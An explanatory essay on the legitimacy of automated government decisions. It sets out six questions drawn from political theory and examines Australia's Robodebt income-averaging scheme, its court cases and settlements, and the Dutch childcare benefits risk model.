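# The legitimacy of automated public decisions, from welfare debts to sentencing

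## What is an automated public decision, and what could make it legitimate?

An automated public decision is a decision by a public body about a particular person in which software makes the finding, selects the case, or supplies a score that an official uses. Examples include tax assessments, speeding fines, student grants, fraud checks and prison sentences. The practice is decades old. Dutch officials began to mechanise the administration of student grants in the mid-1960s, and Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year by people in the Netherlands.

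Much of the controversy comes from a few cases that went badly or ended up in court. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software raised debts against people who had received welfare. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk model selected some families' claims for checking. Some American judges receive a COMPAS score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, before they pass sentence. Each case raised the question of whether the public body had any right to decide in that way, even if the software worked.

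### Three roles and two kinds of software

Software can make the decision itself. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch state has handled most speeding this way since 1990. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers generate and send the fine. No official judges the case unless the driver appeals. Dutch child benefit works similarly. Registering a birth triggers a pre-filled application, which the parents check. In 2014 the computer then made the decision in 77% of cases. The amount later changes when the child turns 6 or 12, and the parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

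Software can also select cases for officials to check. In the Netherlands, the computer settles tax returns unless a set of fraud risk rules flags them for an official to decide. The official therefore decides only about people the software selected, and those people have to find their receipts. This still seems the mildest use of software, since they have not yet lost anything.

Finally, software can advise by giving an official a score or recommendation to consider before deciding, as COMPAS does for judges.

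Automated systems also differ in how they reach a result. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote. For example, driving 15 kilometres an hour over the speed limit carries a fixed fine, and anyone with the table of fines can check the amount. Other systems calculate a risk score, a number that uses data about other people to estimate how likely a person is to do something. A car insurer does not know whether a particular 19-year-old will crash, so it sets the premium using records of how often other young drivers did. Public bodies use the same kind of score to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend or file an incorrect claim.

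Rules and predictive scores fail differently. A rule can misstate the law or be applied to the wrong facts, and a person can point to the mistake in their own case. A score's faults appear only across many people, because someone who was given a 30% chance of reoffending and never reoffends has not shown that the score was wrong. The kind of software also doesn't determine its role. For example, the Dutch tax authority used hand-written rules to select tax returns, and had announced that it would replace them with data analysis.

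### A right to decide

Legitimacy here means a public body's right to make a binding decision, as distinct from its power to enforce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes de facto authority, where a body claims the right to rule and enough people go along with it, from legitimate authority, where the body really has that right. A theory of legitimacy has to explain why a tax office has the right to collect money and a protection racket does not, even though both are able to.

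Accuracy may not be what makes an automated decision legitimate. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) describe a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You have an excellent record as an investor and care about your friend's welfare, so you would manage the money better, but you still have no right to manage it. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who may hold a power from how that person uses it and for what ends, and they place accuracy, fairness and efficiency under "how". They object that much of the writing on automated decisions addresses only how power is used and assumes that this also settles who may hold it.

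The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held, by contrast, that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. This disagreement matters in practice because the usual case for software is that it is more accurate or more consistent than a clerk. On Raz's view, a good enough track record goes some way towards giving a system legitimate authority over people, while on Stone and Mittelstadt's view it gives the system none.

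Gross inaccuracy can end a public body's right to decide, even if accuracy cannot create that right. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a power can come with conditions, and that using it outside those conditions is illegitimate. A legislature that lets an agency recover overpaid benefits gives it the power to collect money that people owe, so an agency that bills large numbers of people who owe nothing has exceeded that power.

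Legality is also distinct from legitimacy, though closer to it. In the continental European tradition, according to Bovens and Zouridis, legality requires that an act rest on a law, that the law supply a standard for the act's content, and that the administration actually apply it. A public body that fails this test has a weak claim to be obeyed, but one that passes may still lack legitimacy, because the law may come from a regime with no right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, which was an illegitimate state even though preventing murder was a good reason to let it enforce its law against murder. A milder version of the problem arises in democracies when a statute plainly allows an agency to decide but no legislator ever considered the formula the agency uses.

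Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision or decision-maker as entitled to obedience. People can be wrong about this. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be more common with automated systems, partly because many are proprietary and closed to inspection, and partly because they seem objective. People also stop questioning an institution once they deal with it every day. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is legitimate.

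### Where the right might come from

The sociologist Max Weber, who shaped how social scientists use the word "legitimacy", considered a regime legitimate when the people under it have faith in it. He named three sources of that faith: tradition, the charisma of a ruler, and trust in legality. He wanted to explain why some social orders last, and thought such faith produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit. The political theorist David Beetham objected that a power relationship is legitimate because it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not because they believe in its legitimacy. The objection fits automated decisions well, since people may put up with a system that offends their own standards because nobody has told them how it works.

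Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asked what arguments could establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against one's own preferences. He found two in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy, from government by the people, requires that binding decisions express what the governed want. Output legitimacy, from government for the people, requires that decisions serve their common interest. Scharpf also placed limits on government under output legitimacy, such as constitutional rights, independent courts and the accountability of office holders, because a government that solves problems by oppressing a minority is not governing for the people.

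Stone and Mittelstadt reach something like the input argument by ruling out two alternatives. They argue that consent cannot justify high-stakes systems, because most people do not understand them and a defendant cannot choose another court. Public reason, the idea that power needs a justification no reasonable person would reject, works best for constitutional basics and helps little with questions such as how many errors of each kind to tolerate. They are cautiously optimistic about the remaining option, democratic authorisation.

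Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that scholars had neglected the process between what goes into government and what comes out. She called the quality of this process throughput legitimacy, and judged it by efficiency, by accountability and transparency, and by openness to consultation. She was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and admits that the borders between the three categories can be fuzzy. The idea also applies fairly well to a benefits office. Somebody who receives a letter demanding repayment did not write the statute and cannot see the national accounts, but they deal directly with the process through the letter, the telephone line and the appeal form.

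There is evidence that people care a great deal about fairness when they deal with public authorities. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) drew on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents and analysed the answers of 652 who had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year. It compared how well their satisfaction and their view of the authorities were explained by how favourable the outcome and treatment had been, and by how fair they thought both were. Judgments of fairness explained on average 24% of the variation that favourability left unexplained, while favourability explained only about 1% of the variation that fairness left unexplained. Seven things affected whether people judged a process fair, including honesty, a chance to state their case, the quality of the decision, the absence of bias and the opportunity to correct errors. Only a third of the respondents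 knew of any agency to which they could have complained.

The 24% covers fair outcomes as well as fair procedures, and people who saw one usually saw the other. Tyler's respondents were also judging human officers and judges, and this study measured their satisfaction and attitudes, not whether they accepted decisions they disliked. *Governing Amid Diversity* cites other research in which procedure did affect people's willingness to accept a third party's decision, and *The Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice* (2014) even states that fair procedure matters more than whether people agree with the result. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* acknowledges that perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy go together, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts by the police to act fairly would substantially improve public cooperation. We can safely conclude that a fair process supports acceptance,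 but not by how much.

### How discretion moved to the designers

All of these theories were written with legislators and officials in mind. Bovens and Zouridis asked what happens to an official's discretion, the room for judgment that a rule leaves to the person applying it, once software handles the cases.

Officials who awarded Dutch student grants used to have a great deal of discretion. They knew their students, phoned them to see how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also gave girls less than boys, because they reasoned that a girl could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for his own education. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their daily decisions in effect become the policy.

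The first computers only stored records and printed letters. But automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail. After that, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy when applicants enter their own data and the remaining staff mostly build, link and maintain the systems.

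Automation kept officials from treating people differently because they had seen them arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which full support from expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions. But automation made decisions less flexible. A public prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, and the new system did not allow this. Bovens and Zouridis consider such rigidity a form of arbitrariness because it ignores facts that ought to matter.

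Discretion remained, however, because statutes contain vague terms that somebody has to define before a computer can apply them. The designers of the student finance system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer who misreads the law gets everyone's case wrong at once, while a clerk who misreads it affects only the cases that clerk handles. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that designing such systems amounts to a form of legislation and needs public control. They proposed that parliaments review in advance how officials will translate new rules into software, that hardship clauses let people raise circumstances the program leaves out, and that citizens be able to inspect the decision trees.

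By 2020, with van Eck as co-author, they had added another group with wide latitude, the data analysts who search records for patterns that suggest whom to investigate. They had also found that the decision rules in the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems were virtually untraceable. Staff had added to old programs for years, and even IT experts could not isolate the rules from the rest of the process. Mistakes could also be hard to correct, because some systems could not delete a retracted entry and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate. Meanwhile, other agencies were drawing on the same data.

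The account has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers large agencies that process routine cases and makes no claim about schools or courts. Some of the studies it reviews found that inspectors kept part of their discretion by behaving strategically, or that front-line staff still used their judgment out of sight. Ministers and senior managers also still have to approve each new application. Practical influence moved while legal responsibility stayed where it was, so a minister can end up answering for a choice that she did not know anyone had made.

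### Six questions

These arguments yield six questions to ask about any automated public decision. The questions apply as much to the method as to each result, because much of the discretion now lies in the method. They do not include whether the public accepts the decision, since people can accept what they ought to reject. A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a correct calculation does not give a public body a legal power it lacks.

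1. Was there lawful authority? The public body needs a basis in law both for the decision and for the way it reached it. Permission to recover a debt is not permission to calculate the debt by any method whatever.

2. Was the result accurate? This is the plainest part of Scharpf's output legitimacy. For a rule-based system it means the right facts and the right reading of the law in each case. For a risk score it means how often the predictions come true across many people.

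3. Did the public body treat people equally? Scharpf's limits on majorities point to this question, and bias was one of the things that Tyler's respondents weighed. A system can be accurate on average and still place most of its errors on one group.

4. Could people learn the reasons and contest them? Schmidt's transparency and Tyler's error correction meet here. What counts is the practical ability to find out why, to challenge the decision and to have it changed, which a formal right of appeal may or may not provide.

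5. Did someone answer for errors? Accountability belongs to throughput for Schmidt and to output for Scharpf. The history of Dutch student grants shows why it is hard to secure when the choice that caused an error lies in a program written years before.

6. Had the public or its representatives approved the method? This is input legitimacy, applied to the software as well as to the statute. Dutch politicians voted for the changes in the law and for the spending on computers. According to Bovens and Zouridis, they never held an explicit debate on whether the transformation itself was desirable.

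## What made Robodebt unlawful, and why did it last more than four years?

Robodebt was the popular name for a very simple rule-based system that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The software took a person's pay for a longer period, often a whole year, and divided it into equal fortnightly amounts. If these amounts exceeded the income the person had reported, it treated the excess as a sign of overpayment. The government later admitted that this gave it no proper legal basis for a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had asserted at least A$1.763 billion of such debts against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

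### From data match to debt notice

Robodebt compared two records of welfare recipients' earnings. Australians on unemployment or student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's payments agency, which used them to set each payment. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each worker, but did not have to say when in the financial year the person had worked.

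*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of the process by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that later investigated the scheme. Where the records disagreed, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. The department counted an overpayment for each fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, then sent a debt notice for the total.

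Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit, correctly reporting an income of zero each time. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 reduces it by half of A$900, or A$450. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in all. With the 10% penalty that the department often added, her bill is A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

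The software had the right total and did the sums correctly, but it put the money in the wrong months. If the employer had entered her exact dates of employment, the software would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. So the bill could depend on how a payroll office filled in a form. Averaging would have given the right answer for a person who earned the same wage every fortnight of the year. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many people on benefits do not earn a steady wage, because their work is casual or intermittent.

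The department then collected the money by reducing the payments of people still on benefits and requiring everyone else to enter a repayment arrangement. If they did not respond, the department could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds.

Many people did not know this was happening. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of the people contacted responded. Letters about old debts went to old addresses. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual income figure because it was accurate, but nobody had warned them that the department would average it and bill them. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It had deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and the debt notices did not explain how the debts were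 calculated.

### Why an average could not prove a debt

The Social Security Act tied a person's benefit to their income in each fortnight, so that people got support when they needed it. Somebody who earned well until December and nothing from January needs help in January, whatever their annual income. An annual figure cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight unless there is other reason to think their pay was steady.

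The Act also allowed the government to recover a payment only if it could prove that the person had not been entitled to it. Robodebt shifted this burden of proof to the recipient. The department calculated a debt from the person's average income and pursued the debt unless the person could show that the average was wrong.

People often could not disprove an alleged debt. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. The department had the legal power to demand the records from employers but mostly did not use it.

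Officials had matched tax data with benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the Commission's overview, they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that did not resolve the matter, required the employer to supply details. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement that the result reflected their actual earnings. Under Robodebt the tax figure alone became sufficient evidence, and the department proposed to apply this approach to 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. It seems to have assumed that each mismatch concealed a debt. But its officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and had probably recovered most of the recoverable money.

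The scheme had other legal problems besides averaging. The department's letters told people that they "need to" respond but did not invoke any of the legal powers that could have compelled an answer. The department also added the 10% penalty without evidence that the person had broken a reporting rule. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, sums up the central illegality as using average income in place of actual income, reversing the burden of proof, and failing to apply the correct standard of proof.

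### Deanna Amato's tax refund

The test case concerned five fortnights in 2012, when Deanna Amato received A$2,882.20 in Austudy, a payment for students. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) describes what happened, largely from agreed facts. In September 2017 the department wrote to an address she had left about three years earlier. A second letter came back marked "return to sender", but the department kept writing to the same address. In February 2018 an officer rang her twice, left messages asking her to call back, and noted that because she had not answered, the averaged data would apply. The department demanded A$3,215.38, including a penalty. Later that year it took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87.

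Amato found out in January 2019. When she contacted the department, an officer noticed that the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received no Austudy. The officer removed that fortnight and left the rest of the debt in place. The department asked her employer and her bank for records only after she went to court. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight but underpaid her by A$485.16 overall.

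The department waived the A$1.48 and returned her refund in August 2019, which might have ended the matter. But she also claimed interest on the refund, and her lawyers argued that the court had to decide whether the debt had been lawful before it could decide whether she was owed interest.

On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to orders in her favour. The court declared the demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the debt. She received A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). A week earlier, the government had announced that Centrelink would stop raising debts based only on averaged tax data.

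Because the government consented, no judge had to rule on a contested argument about averaging. In 2021, Justice Murphy set out a wider principle in declarations covering everyone in a class action. A debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that a person had earned more than they reported, without evidence that their pay was likely to have been constant. The declarations did not rule out averaging where such evidence existed.

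### Four years of warnings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services proposed it to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Social Services' lawyers replied that the Act used actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that mentioned the need for a change in the law. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. The draft avoided the problem by leaving out the word "averaging" and claiming that the way of assessing income would not change.

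An honest proposal would have been hard to pass. The Commission pointed out that it would have retrospectively changed the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and expected that parliament and the public would have objected. A lot of money was also at stake, since the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from data matching.

Once the online system was fully running in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notifications a week. By December the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the main association of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. There were reports of a suicide. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. Instead, ministers insisted that nothing had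 changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission considered an abuse of his power.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, was meanwhile looking into whether the scheme was legal. An in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote a new advice stating that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", and cited no statute or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman this advice but not the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the data. The Commission found this untrue, because the proposal had always included that opportunity.

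People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine a debt and replace the department's decision with its own. In about 29 decisions up to the end of May 2017, the tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department neither changed its method nor appealed. Murphy thought it should have done one or the other, because an appeal would have let a court settle the question for everybody. Instead, the department could lose a case, drop that person's debt and keep billing other people.

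*The Automated Welfare State* (2023), an earlier chapter by Carney, says more bluntly that the government "gamed" the tribunal. It also estimates that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. A right of appeal does not help much if hardly anyone uses it and the agency learns nothing from losing. The Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first decisions on welfare, and that both departments alert senior staff to important ones. It also recommended that the departments either finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

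### Refunds, compensation and corruption findings

The Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted that day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. The court counted 433,000 people affected, while Carney, citing the Commission's report, gives a total of 794,000 debts raised against 526,000 people.

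Refunds had started in July 2020, after the government promised to repay what it had collected on debts calculated by averaging and cancel any unpaid balances. That November it settled the class action on the first day of the trial, for A$112 million including legal costs. Most of the money had already been repaid, so the settlement mainly compensated people for the time the government had held it. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called the affair a massive failure of public administration, but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

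The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the settlement and alleged misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires, among other things, that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The parties reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025.

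On 23 June 2026 a second Federal Court judge set aside the orders that had approved the 2021 settlement, but left the declarations about averaging in place (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). He approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million for compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A company that funded part of the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation.

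People can take A$1,750 from the settlement without proving loss if they paid money towards a debt that rested wholly on averaging, or if they paid more than they turned out to owe. People who paid nothing, or who actually owed at least as much as they paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead claim for individual losses, with a cap of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them, if a robodebt materially contributed to that death. One objector complained that victims would once again have to find evidence from years ago.

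In September 2026 AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would share the compensation and that payments were due before the end of the year. The projections put before Beach gave later dates, with fixed payments finished by February 2027 and individual claims by July 2028.

The settlement means that no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought the case would have been stronger for the years after 2017, when the problems were plain.

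The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct fully (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither faces referral to prosecutors, partly because key admissions they made to the NACC are inadmissible in criminal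 proceedings.

The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. This is in tension with the Royal Commission's finding that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew that the proposal involved averaging and never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claimed full vindication. That may go too far, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. Three months later, Beach still relied on the Royal Commission's account and wrote of "ministerial incompetence".

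### Was automation to blame?

The Royal Commission thought automation was "a key factor in the harm" because of its role in "removing the human element" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Others blamed the policy. Carney's *The Automated Welfare State* argues that automation itself was not the issue, and that Centrelink's older computer systems had protected people from serious errors as the agency lost experienced staff. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, attributed the failure to people's judgment about what the machine could do.

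The critics of the policy are right about its legality. The 2021 declarations concern what evidence the government had, so they would apply equally if a clerk had calculated the debts by hand. The department ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff used the same tax data to raise debts when people did not respond.

Amato's case casts even more doubt on the idea that a human would have helped. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. But Amato's debt came from a later version of the scheme, which began in February 2017 and assigned an officer to each case that remained unexplained. Officers were instructed not to treat the income a person had reported as "suitable information" unless the department had already verified it, but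 averaged tax data could count as suitable. An officer who followed these instructions would have billed Amato even after seeing the income she had reported every fortnight.

The Commission's argument about scale is the stronger one. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year, and with the online system it sent that many letters every week. Automation also made the unlawful policy look profitable, because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. If officers had phoned employers about hundreds of thousands of mismatches, the scheme would have cost far more to run and, since many of the debts were not real, would have raised far less. The government is unlikely to have wanted such a scheme.

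The scheme's main fault was therefore that it removed the inquiry officers used to make before accusing anyone. Bringing officers back did not fix this, because they were still not allowed to make that inquiry. Changing the law would not have been enough either. Parliament could perhaps have authorised averaging, but the woman in the example would then have lawfully owed A$5,850 for months in which she had no income. The government would have had to defend that result in public, which is presumably why nobody proposed it.

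The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automation, 17.1 and 17.2. Under 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review, its website should explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Under 17.2, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness, bias and ease of use.

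The government agreed to consider both ideas, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It has since planned a law on automated decisions, although a newer tool for assessing aged-care needs did not follow the recommendations. If the government had published the averaging rule in 2016, outside experts could have found the mistake within days, and an auditor could have tested the rule on people with irregular work. It is less clear that either step would have stopped the scheme, because the department had been told about the mistake in 2014 and a tribunal had pointed it out about 29 times by mid-2017.

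## How much of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was the algorithm's doing?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefit, in some cases more than €100,000. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in January 2021. To pick applications for officials to check, the authority used a risk score that counted against people without Dutch nationality. Unlike the Robodebt software, the score did not determine what anybody owed. Most of the damage came after this selection, under a harsh rule that officials had devised and the highest court had approved, though many people know the scandal as the case of a discriminatory algorithm.

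Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at up to 96% for low-income households and 33.3% for those with high incomes. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, which was part of the tax authority at the time of the scandal, pays the benefit in advance based on parents' estimates of their income and settles the final amount after the year ends. Families that have to repay the benefit have therefore usually already spent it on childcare, and the poorest families have the most to repay.

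### The all-or-nothing rule

Under the Childcare Act, parents had to have a signed contract with details such as the hourly rate and the child's date of birth, and they were expected to pay part of the cost themselves. The Act did not specify what should happen if they got something wrong. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, traces the agency's way of handling such errors to a memo that an employee wrote in December 2009.

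The memo concerned parents who had not paid their own share. Using a dictionary definition, it argued that the benefit was a contribution towards costs, so a parent who bore no costs could not receive it. It also made a mathematical argument. Suppose care costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90%, and the childminder never asks for the remaining €1,000. The real cost is then €9,000, so the benefit should be only €8,100, which leaves the parents a share of €900. But they will not pay that either, so the cost falls to €8,100, the benefit to €7,290, and so on until nothing is left. This argument is flawed because, if the agency reclaimed the first €900, the parents would have paid 10% of the €9,000 themselves, and the series would stop there.

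The state's lawyers advised the agency to assess each case individually, though they thought it could defend setting the benefit at zero provisionally if parents then had a chance to prove their costs. The agency made zero the general rule for parents who could not show that they had paid their full share. Another statute made people liable for any overpayment in full, and the agency and the courts read this as ruling out leniency. Together, the zero rule and this reading meant that a family could lose its entire benefit, sometimes for several years, over a missing signature or a wrong date of birth. One mother told the inquiry that her troubles began when she declared half an hour too much care to make up for declaring too little the month before.

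In October 2012, officials warned Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, that full recovery would force many parents to repay once or twice their annual salary. He agreed in December to reclaim only the share that parents had failed to pay. That same month, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, ruled in the agency's favour, and his officials then advised him that the law required full recovery. The social affairs ministry declined to change the scheme, and collection began in June 2013.

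The court had first accepted the rule in 2011. Some of the early cases involved large gaps, such as parents who had received €60,000 in a year and could account for only €1,600. But the court kept applying the rule as the gaps became smaller. In a 2016 case, a parent with childcare costs of €9,589.20 still had to account for €296.20. The parent proved a cash withdrawal of €290 and produced the childminder's signed statement that she had received €296, but the court rejected this evidence because there were no receipts. Judges in Rotterdam and The Hague sometimes ruled for parents, but the higher court overturned those rulings when the agency appealed. Two Rotterdam judges described the effects on families at a meeting with the higher court in February 2014, but the higher court did not change its position.

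On 23 October 2019, the highest court finally required the agency to recover money in proportion to the mistake. Parliament had not yet changed the clause on repayment, so the court could presumably have read it this way all along. Unlike the Australian department, which kept averaging incomes even though the tribunal repeatedly rejected the practice, the Dutch agency had the highest court on its side for eight years. It therefore had lawful authority for its earlier rule by the standards of the time, which shows that lawful authority alone may do little to make a rule legitimate.

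### Fraud teams and guilt by association

Some parents came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they used. A team known as CAF investigated childminding agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of organising fraud, working from tips by the police, local health inspectors and other parts of the tax authority. The benefits agency's managers decided to stop the benefits of all customers of the childminding agencies under investigation, and the parents then had to prove their entitlement with documents. The National Ombudsman had criticised an earlier round of suspensions in 2010 because the benefits agency had not properly informed the parents. It had no specific suspicion against them.

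Officials also used nationality in their own investigations. Amnesty International reports that a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Selecting people this way requires only a database that records nationality, not a sophisticated model.

The fraud teams did, however, make some use of the risk model's scores. In December 2021 the government told parliament that CAF investigations at the benefits agency had not used the model. It corrected this four months later, according to the Tweede Kamer report. Staff had added risk scores to tips during screening, and CAF looked at whether a tip involved many applicants with high scores. The scores did not start these investigations, but they may have made some tips look more convincing than they were.

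### How the model chose applications

The agency paid out about 8 million benefits a month and could examine only a few closely. One of its filters, called "high benefit, high risk", picked out anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. The tax authority had developed it for sales tax. With childcare benefit, it mostly caught people with low incomes, because they receive the largest benefits. In 2010 an official suggested refining the filter with a points table that would add 10 points for a foreign nationality, 30 for Nigerian or Dominican nationality and 5 for being a single parent, and subtract 50 for having assets.

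The risk classification model was a more advanced attempt to do the same job. The agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to design it, and managers approved a pilot on 16 April 2013. Five days later, a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the benefits system. In the uproar, staff finished, tested and launched the model over a single long weekend, without writing a functional design or assessing the effects on privacy.

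Experienced staff chose the indicators. Deloitte's method then weighed them all at once by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with those they had judged incorrect. The more closely a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The indicators for childcare benefit included income and whether the applicant was single. The model also included whether a person had Dutch nationality and the age of their citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands get this number around birth, so a 35-year-old whose number is five years old has probably immigrated. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the agency sent the highest-scoring new applications and changes to officials before paying out.

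A model built in this way reproduces the judgments in its training data. If officials had treated a missing signature as an error, or had checked immigrants more often than others, the model would learn to flag similar applications. The inquiry concluded that the agency kept selecting the same groups and so confirmed its own bias. In 2016 Deloitte noted that the agency was not retraining the model regularly and that its staff did not understand what the risk scores meant. The model was originally meant to find applications with mistakes, but the agency came to use it against fraud.

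An official then checked each selected application against the legal requirements and decided what to do. Amnesty International says the official had no information about why the score was high. It also says selection immediately suspended payment, which seems only partly right. According to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of how officials handled the model's selections, new applicants had to wait for their money, while people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until the check was over.

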